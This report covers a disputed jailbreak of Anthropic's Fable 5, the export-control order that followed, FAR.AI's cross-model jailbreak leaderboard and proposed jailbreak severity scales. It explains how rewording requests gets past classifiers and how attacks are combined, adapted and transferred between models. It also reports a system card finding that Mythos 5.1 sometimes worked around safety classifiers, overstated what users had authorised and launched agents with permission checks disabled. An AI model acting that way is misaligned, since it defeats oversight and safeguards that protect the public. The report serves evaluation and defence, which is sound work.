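Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful answers from Fable 5 about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was a set of screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt.

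Anthropic disputed the claim. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

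Much of what Pliny published is irrelevant to the classifiers, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and none of the new classifiers covers psychological manipulation. The chemistry and hacking answers matter more, because Fable 5 was supposed to hand most requests on those subjects to Opus 4.8. If the screenshots show what Opus 4.8 wrote after such a switch, the classifiers worked. Anthropic may have meant this when it referred to answers that were not from Fable 5, though SecurityWeek's report doesn't say. If Fable 5 itself answered a chemistry question, the request got past a classifier that blocks even harmless chemistry.

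Anthropic has the logs that would settle this, and outsiders can't check its account of the answers without them. Pliny's account is no easier to check, because screenshots don't show which model answered or how many attempts failed.

Bruce Schneier (2026), a widely read security expert, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from being used for cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The post is two sentences long and doesn't identify the jailbreak or address Anthropic's reply. Commenters discussed Pliny's claim, and one argued that it meant little in practice because Pliny seemed to have needed a collection of techniques and experience that hardly anyone else has. That may be true, but attackers without that experience can sometimes copy a finished technique.

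### The directive of 12 June

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a large cloud provider. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and that the caller gave no further details. Anthropic says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose script checked his access about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

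The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that no foreign person, "wherever located", could have access to either model without a licence. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

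The Harvard Law Review says the letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, in which the Commerce Department notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government does not publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June.

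### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. According to Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model open-source software with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps.

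Anthropic describes something slightly more serious. It says Fable 5 identified several flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two accounts may refer to the same code, since a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack the fix should stop.

Planting flaws in some of the code was sensible because those flaws could not have been in the model's training data. But neither kind of code tests what is special about Fable 5. People had already found the public flaws, and nobody has said that the planted ones were unusually hard.

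Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced it. If this is right, the researchers could have got the same results from a weaker model without a jailbreak.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for. If the code contained only easy flaws, weak models would find them whether or not the technique also worked on hard ones. In Anthropic's evaluation of finding flaws without hints, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of the target programs and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Anthropic could test whether Amazon's technique unlocks the abilities that the classifiers are supposed to protect by trying it on the programs where only Mythos 5 succeeded. Anthropic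 says that the technique exposed none of these abilities, but its post does not describe such a test.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that this was a bypass. She argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day, and the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. Willison agreed, saying that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Their argument is persuasive about the likely harm, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 refused the first request. The system accepted much the same work when it was described more innocently, and people with worse intentions can reword their requests in the same way.

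Moussouris's reading is the only outside check on Anthropic's account of the report, so her independence matters. Willison quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. She also serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising. But Anthropic chose her, and she does not say that she reran the experiment.

Moussouris and dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings and that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at hacking. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter is weaker confirmation than the number of signatures suggests. The second claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test,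 in which Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

### The government's side

Officials attributed their decision mainly to Anthropic's behavior. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response and said the experience had damaged trust. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg.

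One official did give Axios a reason connected with the model, saying that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, the concern is that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might let someone do something GPT-5.5 can't, so it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. That concern is reasonable, but Amazon's report would support it only if the technique also worked on harder tasks, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

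The government had known about the launch in advance. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, although Axios's source said only that they had not objected.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress also asked which laws the department had relied on for the decision and whether it had consulted other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, answered the second question at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Officials did not explain in any of these statements what they thought the jailbreak could unlock, so the public has no technical account from the government to compare with Anthropic's.

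### The safety margin in practice

Anthropic called the Amazon finding a minor jailbreak because it believed the technique worked only on requests that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers were supposed to block, in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
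| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

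The safety margin consists mostly of the blocked requests in the third category, plus some from the fourth. It makes the classifiers harder to jailbreak as well as more cautious. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and truly dangerous requests score 0.8 or more. A disguise lowers a request's score by 0.2. If the classifier blocks everything from 0.7 upwards, a dangerous request that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.6 and gets through. If it blocks everything from 0.5 upwards, the same disguise still gets a harmless request past, by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.4, but the dangerous one stays blocked. In general, a dangerous request gets through only if

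original score − effect of the disguise < blocking threshold

With the wider margin, someone can report a genuine bypass even though every dangerous request is still blocked. Anthropic claims that Amazon's researchers did this.

Real disguises lower some scores more than others, whereas the example assumes they lower every score equally. Asking for a repair instead of a review may greatly lower the classifier's score for a request about ordinary bugs but have no effect on its score for a request to write ransomware. Another disguise could do the reverse. A margin therefore protects against weak disguises in general, but an attack that exploits a particular weakness in the classifier could lower a score by more than the margin.

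Most of what Amazon obtained looks minor by Anthropic's own categories. Anthropic classes repairing known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, but the researchers had to do several steps by hand, and much weaker models could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak also allows some ambiguous behaviour outside the margin. Under its draft severity scale, a finding that gives an attacker no new capability gets the lowest rating, however it was obtained.

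Anthropic published the detailed categories only after the dispute, so it may have drawn them up to fit what had happened. But it had already made the main distinction on launch day, when it said that the classifiers would block some harmless requests on purpose and separated universal jailbreaks from ones that work only in very limited contexts.

Users noticed the margin. The signatories of the open letter said Fable 5's refusals of basic defensive work had been "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". A wide margin probably also leads to more reports of jailbreaks, because it blocks more harmless requests, which people can try to unblock without seeking anything dangerous.

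### Did three days show that the testing was insufficient?

A critic can fairly say that after months of work on safeguards, the company should have discovered that asking for a repair instead of a review changed the result. The technique seems to have needed little ingenuity, and the White House had Amazon's report on the third day.

But the red-teamers' tasks were attacks, such as building worms, and a tester who only got the model to find an easy bug would not have completed any of them. Before launch, ALICE noticed that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, which is the same general weakness that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic knew about this inconsistency and decided to accept it.

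The three days are calendar time, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports how many hours Amazon's researchers spent or how many of their requests failed. The researchers had access to Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5 and may have practiced on earlier Mythos models, so their work may have started before launch day.

If any bypass within three days proved poor testing, every classifier that has faced serious attack would also count as poorly tested. All of them let some harmless-looking requests through and block others, and a determined person can usually find a request near the boundary. The safest choice for a developer would then be to narrow the margin of harmless requests it blocks, which would leave fewer to report but make dangerous requests easier to unblock.

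The stronger criticism rests on UK AISI's result. Before launch, its experts had a jailbreak that answered single questions about exploiting software flaws, and had begun extending it to longer tasks. This was more serious than anything known to be in Amazon's report. Anthropic disclosed this and launched while that work continued. It estimated that the classifiers would withstand several days of expert attack, so even a universal jailbreak in the first week would have been within its expectations. It relied on detecting and fixing such a jailbreak before anyone could use it widely, and began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days partly for that purpose.

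The testing therefore gave a fairly accurate picture of the safeguards, but Amazon's report does little to show whether several days of resistance is enough for a model this good at hacking. Finding out whether Anthropic launched too early would take an attempt to extend the technique to hard targets, or a completed version of UK AISI's attack.

### The replacement classifier

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks after the order. The government first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, the version without hacking classifiers. On 26 June it approved access for some US organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the approval also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 may have returned sooner than Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because restricting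 who can use a model does not depend on a classifier.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In his statement, reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they end up in the wrong hands. He didn't mention the new classifier.

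Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts its 99% figure is based on. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts of a given kind, a tester needs to make about 300 attempts and see every one blocked. Anthropic can easily run that many, so the figure is believable. To check it, an outsider would need to know the technique in detail and have an account that stayed open through 300 suspicious requests.

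The larger uncertainty is what counts as the same technique. The classifier was trained on one report, and an attacker would change the wording, the programming language, the order of the steps or the excuse. If a variant got through 20% of the time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success, even with the original technique still blocked more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which training on variations of old attacks blocked most later ones, gives some reason to expect fewer variants to get through. But those later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme, and a request to fix code is unusually hard to generalise from because millions of honest users make it every day.

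This is also why the new classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic says it does, without saying how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, but the rise in false positives supports her prediction about defenders.

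The fix may also have done little to limit the help an attacker can get. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the easy flaws in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration. The classifier would reduce risk only where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. If its researchers thought the original safeguards were that strong, the reported jailbreak can't have worried them much, and the department's decision is harder to explain. But Anthropic is the only source for this judgement. In its post, it gives no testing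 hours, success rates or direct quotation, and doesn't say whether CAISI tried variants of Amazon's technique.

### Fable 5 after its return

When Anthropic announced the return, it said that no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that expert red-teamers were still looking for one. It opened a bounty programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks related to hacking, and said it would keep refining the new classifier to reduce false positives.

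Complaints about false positives continued in July, when Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She argued that bugs remain in software even if a model isn't allowed to find them, and that attackers keep working. She doesn't measure how much defensive work the classifiers prevented. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 avoid the problem, but most software maintainers are not Glasswing partners.

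Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In the system card, Anthropic reports that while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with very rare ones in which the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. These cases didn't require an outsider to find a jailbreak, so their frequency can't be estimated from how long red-teamers take to find one.

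## FAR.AI's test of four models with the same attacks

About two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, FAR.AI ran 1,500 prepared attacks against it. FAR.AI used the same attacks, questions and grading on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI (now SpaceXAI). In most of the earlier cases, different people attacked each model with their own methods and questions, so those results can't be used to compare the companies' safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on 29 July 2026, reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

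### Preparing the attacks and the questions

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. It wrote its own general version of each technique, which it could combine with any forbidden request. It rarely copied a public prompt word for word, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. The test therefore measures whether the idea behind a known jailbreak still works, even if the original prompt has stopped working.

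The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI could try only a tiny sample. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work. The random attacks give an estimate of how common weaknesses are, and comparing them with the expert's attacks shows how much skill helps.

All the attacks are static, meaning the attacker writes every message in advance. Some include a follow-up, which is the same whatever the model answers.

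FAR.AI tried these attacks on 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half are openly malicious. The other half are unexplained requests for technical details that have little legitimate use. An attack that only disguises the user's intentions should help less with the unexplained requests, because the information itself is dangerous.

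An open-weight model that FAR.AI had jailbroken wrote most of the requests. Other open-weight models rated the technical requests, since closed models often refused to rate them. Two outside experts then reviewed each one. They mostly agreed, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous work overlaps more with legitimate work.

Before trying any jailbreak, FAR.AI sent each request ten times in plain form. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. Sol and Gemini each answered one request at least once, and Grok answered 15.

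FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions. However, it tested Gemini two weeks before the other three, and it ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning effort in the first round but Gemini and Grok at high effort throughout. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in effort probably helped Gemini and Grok, the two models that did worst.

### What counted as a universal jailbreak

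Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million conversations for the four models, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds and judged each combination of attack, model and subject separately. To pass the first round, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests. To pass the second, it had to work on at least 12 of 24 new ones. In the third, FAR.AI ran the surviving attacks on all 72 requests in the subject and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

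These rounds remove most lucky results. An attack that works on 30% of requests has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, and a screenshot of that one success could look alarming. The same attack has about a 19% chance of passing the first round, and then a 3% chance of passing the second. An attack that works on 80% of requests would pass all three rounds almost nine times out of ten.

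An answer passed only if an AI grader judged that it complied with the request, addressed the original question, and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. The grader did not check whether the details were correct, so FAR.AI's results don't show how much useful help an attacker would have received.

### Results by model and subject

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal in at least one subject. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds these up to 448 and 249 "distinct" universal jailbreaks. Many of these distinct combinations share parts, so the number of separate weaknesses is probably much smaller.

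The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but both tended to work best on the same combinations of model and subject. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

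For each model and subject, the table gives the share of plain harmful requests that the system blocked before the model began to answer, which is what an input classifier is meant to do. It also gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
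| Biological weapons | 100%, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |
| Hacking | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |

Grok and Gemini blocked most biology requests before answering, and biology was the only subject where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. In subjects where they blocked almost nothing, random search found one for a few hundred dollars. Google and xAI had apparently built input classifiers that helped against these attacks, but had concentrated them on biology.

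Sol blocked hardly any chemistry or explosives requests before answering, yet none of the attacks worked reliably on it. Its refusal training, or the checks that run while it answers, must have stopped them, so an input classifier is not the only way to withstand such attacks. Grok's chemistry result shows that an input classifier may not be enough if it catches only some requests.

The test also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models did not always do better. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

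Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results didn't comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI didn't measure how much harm the answers could do, but an attack that gets detailed answers to three quarters of 72 dangerous requests is hard to call narrow.

### Why a different grader can make a jailbreak fail to replicate

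FAR.AI checked its grader against people. Five members of its red team labelled 600 answers, and the grader agreed with their final labels on 89%. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If an attack really works on a share p of requests, the average rate that this grader records is

recorded rate = p × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − p) × 0.023

For an attack that works 80% of the time, this gives about 62%. One team might grade the answers by hand and report 80%, while another repeats the attack with FAR.AI's grader and gets 62%. The second team might conclude that the first had exaggerated, or that the developer had partly fixed the weakness, even though the model behaved the same way both times.

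The grader's errors are worst in biology, where it missed a third of the real successes. If it missed answers at random, a perfect biology attack would score about 67% on average and would reach the 75% threshold less than one time in ten. Grading errors could therefore partly explain the lack of biology jailbreaks. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because ten attacks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3. The grader probably misses borderline answers more often than blatant ones.

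This problem matters less for the two strongest models. FAR.AI's reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the final labels they found no successful jailbreak that the grader had missed.

People also judge inconsistently. Reviewers who saw neither verdict re-examined the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, and they overturned 18 of the human labels. FAR.AI's labellers had written instructions and had practised together, so researchers in different organisations, with different ideas of what counts as harmful help, would presumably disagree more.

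Early research had "no clear standard of practice" for evaluating jailbreaks, according to Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for attacks that translated requests to GPT-4 into a rarely used language, and found that the model's replies were of little use to an attacker. They then graded many known jailbreaks on how specific and convincing the answers were. Most did much worse than the original papers had suggested, because earlier graders had often given credit for any reply that wasn't a refusal.

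Later work found the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that using a stricter grader was alone enough to make a very successful translation attack look almost useless. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered success rates simply by requiring the grader to judge an answer harmful ten times out of ten before they counted it.

Newer benchmarks are designed to make grading less arbitrary. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a collection of over 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, uses a separate checklist for each prompt and a panel of AI graders instead of what the company calls "brittle keyword-based checks". A checklist helps other teams apply the same standard, but a wrong answer can still score well if it mentions the right topics.

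Reproducing a jailbreak therefore requires the original grader as well as the prompt. Saving the model's original answers is even better, because a second team can grade them itself and find out whether a different result comes from the model or the grading.

### What the prices mean

FAR.AI's headline figures are $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two. The more detailed estimates in the table assume an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on 103 more or less varied requests. The cost is roughly

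price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation: with that many attempts, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting an attack that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time. Confirming that a jailbreak is reliable can therefore cost much more than getting one success. Without the eight-request screen, the estimated cost of jailbreaking Grok on chemical weapons rises from $102 to $719.

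The estimated cost also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok for hacking at $24, compared with $206 in the table. The lower figure appears to be FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. That makes a model look cheaper to break if many of the jailbreaks are near-copies. The estimate in the table corrects for this.

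The post also overstates what $58 was enough for by claiming that it paid for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

The $14,000 figure is a different kind of number, since FAR.AI never found the jailbreak it is pricing. If a share p of random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be

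(1 − p)^1000

The chance that every attack fails falls to 5% when p, the success rate of each attack, is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work, and it uses this limit to calculate a minimum average cost. If it had tried twice as many attacks without success, the minimum would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards.

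The prices are what someone who already has FAR.AI's software would pay for queries. They don't include the work of building the software or any delay from account bans.

### Why "none found" does not mean secure

GPT-5.5 withstood all 1,500 attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in six hours that got the model to help with hacking. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, which may account for some of the difference. That explanation fits Sol's results less well, because the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before Sol's launch and expected to find more.

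The two results are compatible because the Institute's experts could change their approach after each failure. An attacker who sees that a request got past the input classifier but not the output classifier can keep the request and work on disguising the answer. A static attack doesn't use this information. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because each one needs a long search against the live model, which would have been too expensive to run for many attacks and requests.

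Tests by Cisco suggest that letting attackers adapt can change how models rank as well as their scores. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 closed models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single message and 73% when the attacker could adapt over several messages. The rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate in longer conversations, about 8%.

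Cisco's adaptive attacks also used more messages, so the results don't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of having more messages. Either way, a model's score on single messages poorly predicted how it would do against a persistent attacker.

### Why fixed attacks are still useful for comparing developers

Adaptive tests are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but their results are hard to compare. If one team jailbreaks Fable 5 in two days and another jailbreaks Sol in six hours, the difference could come from the models, the teams' skill or access, or luck. With fixed attacks, every model gets the same messages, and FAR.AI can resend them when a developer releases a new version.

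The gap FAR.AI found between Fable 5 and Gemini is too large to be luck. If a random attack were as likely to be universal on Fable 5 as on Gemini, the chance of finding no universal attacks in 1,000 would be less than one in ten million.

A fixed test can also show conclusively that a model's safeguards are weak. If simple combinations of mostly public techniques got past Grok 4.5's safeguards, an expensive adaptive search isn't needed to show that they were weak. An adaptive test is the natural next step for a model that passes.

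Adaptive tests have also found large differences between developers. Davies says the UK AI Security Institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others'. This tenfold gap is much smaller than the one in FAR.AI's prices, which is more than hundredfold. This may be because a strong defence against known techniques slows experts less than it slows a random search.

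Developers can train against a fixed test, which is its main weakness. FAR.AI removed operational details from the public version of its report but gave the companies the full version before publication. This was right for safety, but it makes the same attacks less informative in a later test. F5, which sells security products, tests models every month. In August, F5 Labs ranked Grok 4.5 last, with a security score of 45.20, and Fable 5 first, with 98.01. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31. F5's index does not replicate FAR.AI's test, but Grok's higher score is a good reason not to apply FAR.AI's July result to later versions of Grok. xAI may have made its safeguards much stronger, or only better at stopping the kinds of attack that such indexes use.

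FAR.AI's relationship with the developers could also have affected the results. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, mentions that FAR.AI tests models for developers before launch. OpenAI had already fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI found in GPT-5. A company that has worked with FAR.AI may have an advantage in a test that uses some of the same ideas, although its users also benefit from the fixes.

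One compromise is to let people adapt their attacks to some models and reuse the ones that work on others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public contests and keeps its test questions private. Of the 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages in a November 2026 contest, 1,179 got past at least one model's safeguards. Across all models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

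In Gray Swan's separate test of biological misuse, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 45% chance of at least one success against Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

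### Whether an attack on one model works on another

FAR.AI's results are also evidence of how well attacks transfer between models, because the expert did not design the 500 attacks for any particular model. 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 were universal on both, though not necessarily in the same subject. Attacks therefore transferred easily between these two weakly defended models. None was universal on Fable 5 or Sol, the two strongly defended models, so by this strict standard none transferred to them.

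It is not surprising that the same attack can work on several models with ordinary safeguards. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, notes that the leading companies all use the same basic techniques to build guardrails. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard found that a jailbreak of ChatGPT's image safeguards also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). An Italian study of 31 AI systems found that one kind of stylistic rewriting got past the safeguards of models from several developers.

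Checking whether an attack works on other models can take longer than finding it. One researcher took two to three hours to jailbreak a first model and about three days to confirm that the result held on three of four models. A launch-day report would normally include only the time taken to jailbreak the first model.

One company's safeguards can achieve less when attacks transfer easily to weaker models. If Fable 5 refuses to help someone, that person can try Grok, so FAR.AI argues that overall safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model. This argument is most convincing for knowledge that all four models have. If only the strongest model has an ability, such as building difficult exploits, its own safeguards matter most.

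### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with weapons or hacking. FAR.AI suggests several layers of protection, including independent checks on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations.

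The standard is deliberately low. It leaves out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI says a model can meet it and still be insecure. Its advantage is that it is clearly achievable, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had models that passed. FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

Naming the models makes such a requirement practical. MLCommons, an industry group, tested 39 systems in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark, and 35 of them got a lower grade for resisting jailbreaks than for ordinary safety. But it withheld the systems' names, so a buyer could not use the results to choose between them.

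A more serious gap in the standard is that FAR.AI's test includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Fable 5 blocked every plain harmful request before answering, but Anthropic had just made its classifiers stricter and acknowledged more false positives in ordinary coding. Some of Fable 5's robustness may therefore have come from stricter blocking that also stops legitimate requests, and FAR.AI's results can't show how much.

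Other benchmarks test models on both harmful and harmless requests. *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to refusals. A minimum standard could also set a maximum false positive rate, so that developers could not pass simply by blocking more.

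## Rating and reporting jailbreaks after release

FAR.AI's proposed standard is for judging a whole model. Once a model is public, its developer also has to judge individual jailbreaks as people report them and decide which to fix first. The reports are unlikely to stop. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

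Makers of ordinary software have the same problem with security flaws, which they have rated from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. In 2026, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Both scales give points for speed and for some kinds of reproducibility, but the most important score on both is for whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything new.

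### Anthropic's scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in early July 2026, just after it restored access to Fable 5. Quartz reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are also working on the scale, so Amazon is helping to decide how to rate reports like its own.

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
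- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

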